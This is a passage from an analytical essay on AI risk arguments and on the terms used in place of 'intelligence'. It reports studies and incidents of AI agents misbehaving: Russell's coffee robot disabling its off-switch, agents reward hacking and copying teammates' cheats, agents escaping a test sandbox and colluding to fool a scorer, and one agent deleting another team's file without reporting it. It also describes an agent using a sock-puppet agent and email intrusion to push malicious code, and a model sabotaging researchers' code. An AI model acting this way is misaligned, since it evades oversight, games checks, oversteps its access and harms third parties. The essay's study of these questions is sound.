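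Narayanan and Kapoor accept this result for chess, where speed of calculation matters a great deal, but Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". They think that in many other areas chance limits what anyone can achieve, and that people are already close to the limit. According to the reply, evidence has refuted their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. The reply also gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stayed at about 40 per cent until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. If the same happened in most kinds of work, people would add little to the decisions of the systems they use. They might still be able to switch the systems off, but a test that compares the quality of decisions can't show whether they would succeed.

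## What the differences imply for AI risk

Many writers try to predict what future AI systems would do from how machines differ from people, and they reach opposite conclusions. Some argue that human ambition came from evolution, so a machine that never evolved may have no wish to rule anyone. Others argue that sympathy evolved too, so such a machine may have no reason to spare anyone who gets in its way.

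### Machines without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear a takeover by machines confuse intelligence with motivation. In humans the two go together because natural selection is competitive and favoured ancestors who sought status as well as those who solved problems. Engineers who build a problem-solver don't have to add a wish for status. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2019, comparing intelligence to horns, which don't make an animal want to dominate others. LeCun has also argued that orangutans, though clever, have hardly any urge to dominate because they don't live in groups.

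This argument assumes that a machine would seek power only if it had a drive like ours. Russell challenged the assumption in an online debate with LeCun in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but it can first press a button that disables the person. If there is any chance the person will switch it off, pressing the button makes the robot more likely to fetch the coffee, so a robot that plans perfectly will press it. The robot doesn't need to fear death or enjoy power to do this. Survival and resources are useful for many other goals too.

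LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. Suppose that each coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and that its makers have added a penalty of 5 for pressing the button. Each day, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off for good before it fetches the coffee. If its job is to fetch a single coffee, pressing the button gains it 0.01 and costs it 5, so it leaves the button alone. If its job is to fetch one every day for 1,000 days, it can expect to deliver only

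0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99

coffees without pressing the button, and 1,000 if it presses it. It now gains 901 at a cost of 5. The engineers could raise the penalty to 10,000, but they would also have to define what earns it. A robot that lured the person out of the kitchen every morning would get the same benefit without touching the button.

Russell's example doesn't show that machines in general would behave like this. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered an agent with randomly chosen desires and found that it leans towards choices that leave it more options later. But keeping options open is different from trying to survive. Suppose the agent can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same offer again each time it survives. Most of its possible futures begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will probably pull it. Developers don't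 choose a machine's goals at random, so it matters more whether the goals they train into it are like fetching one coffee or like fetching a thousand.

Pinker and LeCun give a good reason not to expect a machine to love power for its own sake, at least if nobody trains it to. Their argument applies less clearly to language models, because these learn partly from the writing of people who loved power.

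### Machines without sympathy

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depends on particular facts about our evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups where people benefited from helping one another, and they probably understood others partly by imagining themselves in their place. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a machine that becomes good at predicting people in some other way may understand them without caring about them. Such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile, just as builders pouring a foundation may destroy an ants' nest without disliking ants.

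Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training can supply the missing sympathy. They compare it with natural selection, which in effect trained our ancestors to survive and reproduce. A taste for sweetness helped because sweet foods were rich in energy, but people now sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which provides almost none. Before chemists separated sweetness from energy, an observer could have mistaken our ancestors' desire for sweetness for a desire for energy, because the sweet foods they found, such as fruit and honey, provided both. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a powerful machine would similarly pursue whatever happened to accompany good behaviour during its training, even when that no longer involved behaving well.

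Researchers have seen small versions of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Either strategy would have produced perfect behaviour in training.

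Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research study whether language models behave well because they are seeking a reward. They instil contrasting beliefs in copies of the same model. Suppose one copy has learned that graders like short answers, and another that they like long ones. If the copies then write answers of different lengths, they are probably aiming at the grade.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend the optimistic view in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They point out that parents can reward or punish a child but can't directly change its brain, whereas developers can read and change every weight in a model, restart it, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They also argue that because training works directly on the weights, it would tend to remove any plotting against people and put the capacity the model had used for it to better use.

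Belrose and Pope also think values are easy to learn. Nearly everyone in a society shares the basic ones, and children pick them up within a few years, so the values can't be very complicated. Language models already judge many moral questions well. Belrose and Pope therefore expect a model to absorb human values before it is capable enough to resist correction, and to help keep its successors safe. They put the risk of a catastrophic takeover at about 1 per cent.

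Belrose and Pope's essay names two important ways in which training differs from evolution: developers can intervene at any point, and models learn from text that is full of kindness. But developers can read every weight without understanding what the weights do, and training corrects only what affects the score. Suppose two models give identical answers to every training question. One aims to help people, while the other aims for a high score and knows that helpful answers earn it. Their losses are the same, so training on those scores would not favour the helpful model. Belrose and Pope could reply that scheming takes extra work, which training would eliminate. Whether it does depends partly on how often the graders make mistakes, since a model that studies the graders can exploit every mistake.

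### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton argues that the danger is greater because identical networks can share what they learn much faster than people can. Suppose three copies of a network start with one of their weights at 0.50. After each processes a different text, the copies would change that weight by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The training program averages the changes, which gives +0.02, and sets the weight to 0.52 in every copy. Each copy has now learned something from all three texts. This works because the weight does the same job in each copy, whereas two human brains have no matching connections to average.

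One can roughly compare the speeds in bits. (A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second, although people speak some of the languages much faster than others. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 trillion bits. Sending all of them takes:

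- about 112 seconds over a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second
- about 910 years by non-stop speech

The comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because most of those bits carry information the receiver already has. A person can say in two seconds that a bridge has closed, and the listener already knows enough to take another road. Copying has its greatest advantage with skills that people can't put into words. People can't learn to play the violin from lectures alone, whereas a copy of a network has all the original's skills from the start.

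Hinton's comparison doesn't show what machines would do with the advantage of pooling what they learn. To conclude that they would be more dangerous, one has to assume that pooling helps them more than it helps the people in charge of them. Developers normally control the exchange of weights and can use it to correct a fault in every copy. Energy use also matters. Hinton remarks, in a passage that Whittle and Salvado quote, that people can imagine the future "on a cup of coffee and a slice of toast", whereas each running copy needs chips and electricity.

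Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose five people check a design, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the checkers are instead five copies of one model, each also with a 10 per cent chance of missing the flaw, they may all miss it for the same reason, and the chance that all five miss it could stay close to 10 per cent.

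Copying also makes theft easier, since a spy could carry away a model's weights on a disk but not a scientist's skill. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, therefore wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He argues that otherwise a rival country could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

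Agents can also influence one another without exchanging weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anything from their teammates. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Catching the cheat gave little protection, since 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt.

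The habit also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. People also copy colleagues who cut corners, so the tendency is not unique to AI. The danger comes more from how many agents a company can run at once and how quickly they read what the others have written.

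An incident in July 2026 shows that this can happen outside a planned experiment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

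### Brain-like systems as the greater danger

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, fears machines that learn more like humans do. In his account, the brain has two main parts. One, which includes the cortex, starts with very little knowledge and learns throughout life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for other people's approval. These drives determine what the learning part comes to want. Byrnes thinks that engineers may discover how the cortex learns long before anyone understands the social drives. They could then build a machine that learns at least as well as a person but has no more concern for others than a psychopath has.

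Byrnes considers today's language models safer because most of their ability comes from imitating text. A model that has learned what people write when someone asks for help will tend to help. A brain-like system would instead work out for itself what earns its reward, and find strategies no person had written down. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would reliably make such a system kind. He also expects it to need far less computing power than a language model, so a small group might develop it before anyone else noticed.

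The danger here is a machine that learns the way a brain does but lacks the drives that make most people care about one another. Making it more like a brain by adding such drives could therefore make it safer, which is partly why Byrnes studies human social drives. LeCun has proposed a design with a learned model of the world and built-in drives, and he is more confident than Byrnes that engineers can choose suitable drives. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun hadn't explained how to specify them.

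Nobody has built the kind of system that Byrnes fears, so his argument is a prediction. It is also less reassuring about language models than it was a few years ago, because developers now train them much more on rewards after they have learned to imitate text. As this training goes on, imitation limits their behaviour less. His argument seems to depend mostly on the difference between imitation and reward, and a system that resembles a brain in no other way could still learn mainly from rewards.

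### Cheating rates among similar models

AI systems of the same general type can behave very differently. Today's leading models are all neural networks that first learned to predict text and then learned from rewards, but some cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company launched in December 2026, compares 20 of them on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

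The test counts it as cheating if an agent tampers with the program that scores it, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In an example that Faisal describes, someone asked an agent to free space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

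| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even models from the same company differ a lot. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. The differences between models most likely come from how developers trained them, although the models also differ in size and ability. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because the true figure for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between 4 and 50 per cent is too large for chance to explain.

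A low cheating rate does not prove that a model is safe. If a company gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day and the rate stayed at 0.8 per cent, the model would cheat on 80 of them. Some kinds of cheating are also harder to detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses another language model to read everything an agent did and label anything that broke the rules. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers.

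Mechanism could still matter, despite the tracker's results. All these models might share a weakness that appears only in untested situations or when they become more capable, and a brain-like system might behave differently from all of them. But knowing only that a model is a neural network trained on text isn't enough to predict whether it will cheat in one run in a hundred or in most runs.

### Training that rewards the score

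Christiano helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that this gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from an incentive to help. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton regard the method as a temporary fix.

Training can favour the wrong model when graders make mistakes. Suppose that graders mark 95 out of 100 questions correctly, but on the other five give full marks to a wrong answer that sounds better instead of the right one. A model that always gives the right answer scores 95, while a model that always gives the answer graders prefer scores 100. Training moves towards the second model, although the first would be better for users. The precision of training that Belrose and Pope describe makes this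 problem worse, because training also precisely rewards exploiting the graders' mistakes. Better graders would narrow the gap, but someone has to be able to tell which answers are right, and this becomes harder as models take on work that people can't easily check.

Christiano gave an example from a UK AISI safety test of Anthropic's Claude. In Field's account, an agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The agent's task is enough to explain this behaviour, without assuming the motives an ambitious human fraudster might have for doing the same.

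*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk over the next year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and that there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence in that time if nobody slows down. He expects better graders and corrected rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. These numbers are personal judgements about several uncertain steps, and the evidence that models exploit their graders supports only one of those steps.

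An Anthropic experiment from 2025 suggests how cheating might lead to worse behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals, though nobody had rewarded it for either. When it worked as a programming agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the researchers' code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

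The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still learned to cheat, but the harmful behaviour elsewhere disappeared. This is strange if training simply makes rewarded actions more likely, since the rewards were the same. It is less strange by comparison with people. Someone can bluff all evening at poker and remain honest at work, whereas someone who fiddles his expenses may come to think of himself as dishonest. The model had been trained on a great deal of human writing, in which cheats often do other bad things but poker players needn't.

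The experiment therefore supports each side only in part. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training can produce effects that developers never asked for. But the way the effects spread seems to follow human ideas about character, which supports Belrose and Pope's view that human text strongly influences what a model becomes. That influence isn't always good. Developers have also found it hard to spot such problems in advance. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of the misbehaviour behind its cybersecurity incidents in 2026. It has since added a security exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules, to see what the model does.

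### Which claims need a comparison with people

Some claims about risk depend on how machines resemble people, but others require only a measurement.

| Claim | What one has to compare with people |
| --- | --- |
| Machines won't seek power, because they never evolved a drive to dominate | The causes of power-seeking |
| Machines won't spare people, because they never evolved sympathy | The causes of sympathy |
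| Copies will learn faster than people by pooling their experience | The speed of sharing |
| A system could overcome the people who try to stop it | Ability at particular tasks, such as hacking and persuasion |
| Training that rewards high scores can teach a model to cheat | Nothing |
| A certain model cheats too often for a certain job | Nothing, unless a person would otherwise do the job |

The claims about missing motives are the hardest to establish, because they require a theory of where human motives come from and a theory of what training produces. Claims about speed and ability compare how well machines and people perform, not how they work. Christiano's definition of a takeover, which Wells quotes, is also about ability. It describes a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals make the important decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone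 trying to stop the US military alone. AI systems could fit this description whether or not they worked like brains.

In Toronto, Hinton likened a person supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He has elsewhere named an exception, a baby that gets its mother to do what it needs. But evolution gave mothers a strong urge to respond to crying, and that urge explains the baby's control better than any difference in intelligence does. Nobody knows whether a machine could have such an urge, so neither comparison is a reliable guide to how well people could supervise a superintelligence.

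## Terms proposed in place of "intelligence"

People can measure a cheating rate such as Gray Swan's without a theory of intelligence, so they can discuss at least some risks without using the word "intelligence". Several writers want to avoid the word altogether. Their case is stronger if the word itself changes what people believe about a machine, and researchers have tested whether it does by describing the same technology in different ways.

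### Experiments on wording

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, to rate a system. Each person was told only one of ten terms for it, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program". On a scale from 1 to 5, competence ratings averaged 4.01 for "artificial intelligence" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model", a gap larger than the typical spread of answers among people who saw the same term. The choice of term accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in ratings of competence and 14 per cent in ratings of humanlike traits such as having intentions.

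*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) cites research showing that people associate "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems", "sophisticated statistical models" or "machine learning". Langer and colleagues found the same, but "computer" scored at least as high for competence as "artificial intelligence", at 4.23, and "computer program" scored 4.10. The word "intelligence" therefore can't explain all of the differences in perceived competence. "Artificial intelligence" did get the highest rating for humanlike traits, although at 2.39 it was below the middle of the scale.

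The participants also judged whether the system would be better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these judgments. The researchers suspect that once people compare a machine with a human, they think of it as "not a human", whatever it is called. If so, the word may matter less in arguments about superintelligence, where machines are also compared with humans.

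In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. A manager or a machine either evaluated his customer calls or assigned him a machine part to check. The table gives their average trust in the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7, for five of the seven descriptions.

| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris's calls | Assigning Chris a part to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
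| An artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| An algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| A computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| A sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |

In this experiment, people trusted "an artificial intelligence" less than any other machine to evaluate Chris's work, although critics of the word "intelligence" often worry that it makes people trust machines too much. Among the machines, people trusted the "statistical model" most to evaluate the work but least to assign parts, so no term earned the most trust in both tasks. The task also affected trust more than the name did. Trust in the "artificial intelligence" differed by 2.46 points between the two tasks, whereas calling it a statistical model raised trust in the evaluation by 1.19 points.

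Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, tested the same worry in another way in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They asked 954 people which product they would trust more in each of eight invented pairs, such as two shopping assistants. One product in each pair, chosen at random, was described in humanlike terms and the other in neutral terms. Overall, people did not place more trust in the products described in humanlike terms. Words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", may be an exception. In the first of two studies, for each of the four products in this group, between 54 and 64 per cent of the people who chose it had seen its humanlike description, where 50 per cent would mean that the wording had no effect.

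A newer experiment measured opinions about AI in general. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States before and after they read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version stating that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read one stating that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared how much each group's opinions changed on 13 measures, including whether people might lose control of AI. On 12 of them, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and on the remaining one it was inconclusive.

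Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society worsened and they became less confident in safety testing, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control. Content therefore seems to matter more than style, at least in a single sitting. However, both versions of the neutral articles called the technology "AI", so Hou and colleagues tested only the language around the name.

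Describing the whole relationship between people and language models may have more influence than single words. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment with 470 people, who either watched a video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated how much the models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. As the title indicates, the companion video affected the ratings.

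### McDermott's warning

Researchers can also mislead themselves. Drew McDermott criticised his own field for this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers at the time liked to name parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott wrote that a researcher who does this is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised calling such a part G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. He called the original names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell later listed their lure among the common fallacies about AI, according to levon003's *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

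Good research on model internals passes McDermott's test. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Claude's "pre-eclampsia" features, Claude suggested asking about a different symptom. The experiment would have been just as convincing if they had called the features G0034.

People who propose other terms are in effect replacing the word "intelligence" in a sentence about an intelligent machine and seeing whether the sentence is still believable. The word can't be tested by suppression, because it doesn't name a part that anyone could suppress.

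### Capabilities

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, recommends "capabilities" or "competence" in discussions of catastrophic risk, and "superhuman capabilities" instead of "superintelligence". She gives five reasons:

- People associate intelligence with being human, conscious or alive, or with having emotions, and a system needs none of these to be dangerous.
- The word has associations with harmful beliefs and ideologies.
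- People dismiss impressive achievements as not "true" intelligence, although the risk depends on what a system can do.
- "Intelligent" suggests skill at mathematics more than skill at politics, but manipulation and deception may be more dangerous.
- The word is so abstract that it can become an ideal no real system could meet, whereas it is natural to ask how competent a system is at something in particular.

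The third reason fits the exchanges about the *Nature* comment well. Vannacci and Maudlin could deny that any language model is intelligent and still agree that one had found a flaw in a bank's security.

Krakovna doesn't want to ban the word "intelligence", since someone who studies whether a system really understands the world may need it. But she worries that arguments about understanding distract people from arguments about danger.

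Some of Krakovna's readers objected that "capabilities" hides why abilities arrive together. If deception is just one capability on a list, people will ask why anyone would build a system that has it. Krakovna answered that deception can come as a side effect, because a model that is useful to people and good at modelling the world has much of what it needs to deceive them. One reader pointed out that the strength of a robot's arm is also a capability, and suggested adding phrases such as "cognitive ability" and "general problem-solving ability". Varying the phrase may help people notice when an argument makes sense to them in one wording but not in another.

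The objection is reasonable, but "intelligence" has the opposite fault, because it suggests that a single ability explains the others. Benchmark results haven't yet shown whether one does. "Capabilities" leaves the question open, as long as writers who use it add that the abilities have tended to improve together.

Bender objects to "capabilities" for a different reason. In a footnote to her encyclopedia article, she argues that people who attribute capabilities to a model are extrapolating from its results on a finite set of test questions, without a theory of how it gets them. This is a real danger, as with the system that could answer questions about diagrams without the diagrams. It matters less when people want the result itself. Anyone who has checked an AI system's refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis knows, without extrapolating, that the proof is correct.

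Replacing the word "intelligence" also leaves one disputed step unresolved. Krakovna argues that humans drove other species to extinction because of general capabilities such as language and technology. This restates the familiar comparison with other animals in terms of capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that technology and institutions account for most of human power.

### Generality

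Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend measuring generality instead of intelligence. They point out that models with better scores on the ARC puzzles aren't always the ones that people prefer to use. They also think it unnecessary to suppose that a hidden trait called intelligence explains good performance, since overlapping demands of different tasks could explain it, much as Thomson suggested for people. In their definition, the generality of a model *M* is its expected performance on a task drawn at random:

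*E*(*M*) = Σ *Q*(*t*) · *f*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q*(*t*) is the probability of drawing that task. (For an infinite range of tasks, an integral may replace the sum.)

Someone has to choose *Q*, the probability of each task, and that choice can change which system counts as more general. Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. Suppose one robot scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 at these sports, and another scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. If all three sports are equally likely, the first robot is more general, with an average of 0.60 against 0.57. If half of all matches are polo and the rest are split equally between the other two sports, the second robot is more general, with an average of 0.60 against 0.45.

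This is the weighting problem of Legg and Hutter's formula. If tasks are environments and *Q* is proportional to 2^(−K), generality is the same as their "universal intelligence", apart from a constant factor. Dhar and colleagues have renamed the quantity and let people choose the weights. This is useful to a company that knows what work its customers want done, but it doesn't produce a neutral ranking.

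Dhar and colleagues see that a plain average changes with the choice of tasks. It also hides differences between models, since one that passes every easy task and fails every hard one can have the same average as one that does the reverse. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plot the average success at each level, ψ(*h*). But ψ(*h*) is still an average over *Q* at each level. Proving a theorem and settling a strike might be equally difficult, and a model's average at that level would then depend on how many of each the test included.

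Their single number for generality has another problem. They measure how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, call the spread *S*, and define generality as 1/*S*. Suppose one model succeeds at everything up to difficulty 1 and at nothing harder, while another succeeds at everything up to difficulty 4. For a model that succeeds at everything up to difficulty *a*, their formula gives

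*S*² = *a*³/12

So *S* is about 0.29 for the weaker model and 2.31 for the stronger one, and their generality scores are about 3.5 and 0.43. The stronger model can do everything the weaker one can, and much more, yet its generality score is about one-eighth as high. Few people would accept this measure as a replacement for "intelligence".

### The length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that people can understand without any theory. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not the model. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

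In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that one can leave a model to do three days' work and expect it to succeed. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. With a horizon of *h* hours, the probability of completing a task of *t* hours is then

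*h* / (*h* + *t*)

With *h* = 27, the model succeeds at half of 27-hour tasks, 90 per cent of 3-hour tasks and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 16 minutes. The success rate needed depends on the use. A hacker who can try again after every failure may be content with 50 per cent, while a hospital would want more than 99 per cent.

The measure also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a program can check many of the answers, so they leave out much of the judgement that Epoch AI found models lacked in its own tests. The time a task takes doesn't show what kind of ability it requires. A skilled person might need 27 hours to repair a program or to talk a colleague into breaking the rules, and a model could be good at one of these and bad at the other.

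### Automation

Some critics would also avoid "capabilities". In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, announced she would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Inie and colleagues use the term "probabilistic automation" for systems built on the statistical analysis of large datasets. They find that discussions become clearer when people name the task a system automates.

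Bender and Inie also ask writers to talk about "functionalities" instead of capabilities, and about what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". They want writers to always state who is using the model to do what. If a writer says that a bank automated its loan decisions, readers know whom to complain to, but saying that a chatbot "decided" to reject a loan application leaves out the bank.

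After hearing Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna present their book, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) agreed in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* that replacing "AI" with "matrix manipulations" helps to break a spell. But he complained that they had said what AI isn't and hardly anything about what it is, although developers are building real technologies with real effects. The term "matrix manipulations" doesn't distinguish a language model from a program that rotates a picture, since both multiply matrices.

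Deflating terms can also mislead people by assuming that a system lacks an ability, which is the opposite of the mistake McDermott warned against. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes a language model as a text-prediction engine that performs exactly the same operation whether its answer is true or invented. This is correct at the level of arithmetic, but Claude's features for familiar names help determine whether it answers a question or says that it doesn't know. Someone who thinks only of text prediction has no reason to look for such a difference.

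Terms that describe AI by its use fit some risks badly. Nobody was using Claude to send the police an invented tip, and asking what the model was good for makes no sense in that case. Saying that Anthropic ran a test with access to the web correctly identifies who was responsible. But an engineer who wants to prevent the next incident also has to describe what the system did when it met an obstacle, and verbs such as "worked around" are hard to avoid.

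*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) looks for a middle way by describing each capacity separately and calling some systems "agentic tools". These can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, but how people design and use them still determines their objectives. The term fits an agent that repairs software as instructed. However, Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful systems to pursue objectives that nobody specified. Such a system would not be an agentic tool, and calling it one would not make it safe.

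A new technical term may also acquire the old one's problems. The philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni argue that many AI terms, including "agent", "alignment" and "hallucination", have both a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one. Their abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026).

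### Laws and safety frameworks

Legislators have had to define AI without an agreed definition of intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words. Neither definition mentions intelligence, thought or any resemblance to people.

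The OECD's definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives" in 2019, but in 2023 the OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives". Under the old wording, a lawyer might have argued that a system pursuing something nobody had asked for was not an AI system. The new wording covers such a system without requiring proof that it wants anything.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) examined more than 80 official and technical documents and found that most definitions in laws and standards derive from the OECD's. They argue that the unclear line between a *model* and a *system* makes it hard to tell who has which legal duties. They suggest that a model consists of the trained weights and the network's design, while a system also includes the parts that handle inputs and outputs. The distinction can decide who is guilty of a crime,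 as when a Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material because it found that their additions, not the underlying model, had caused the obscene output.

Words with human associations still enter policy in other ways. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that calling an output the system's "judgement" can make it less clear who is accountable.

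A definition this broad also covers a spam filter, so it can't identify the dangerous systems. The AI Act uses generality and capabilities to do that. A "general-purpose" model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently, and the strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but developers may find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation.

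AI companies set *capability thresholds* in their safety frameworks, their own rules for deciding which precautions a model needs. Anthropic, for instance, has a threshold for models that could help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel kinds. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A biologist can dispute such a judgement by pointing to an experiment, which would be much harder if the rule applied to any model "more intelligent than a chemist".

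### "Super intelligence"

President Donald Trump proposed a grander term while researchers and legislators were looking for narrower ones. Sinha reports that at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Trump called for renaming advanced AI "super intelligence" and told leaders that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha sees the new name as one more in a long series of metaphors that distort policy, including "rogue" agents and "breakouts".

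The name doesn't fit today's systems on Bostrom's definition, because they are far ahead of people in some areas but not in virtually all of them. Trump's slogan also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. Bostrom and Russell use such terms to warn that the builders may lose control, in which case nobody would win the race. The same word can therefore support a race or a slowdown, depending on what people assume about control.

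### One claim in each vocabulary

The table restates a common warning in the main vocabularies.

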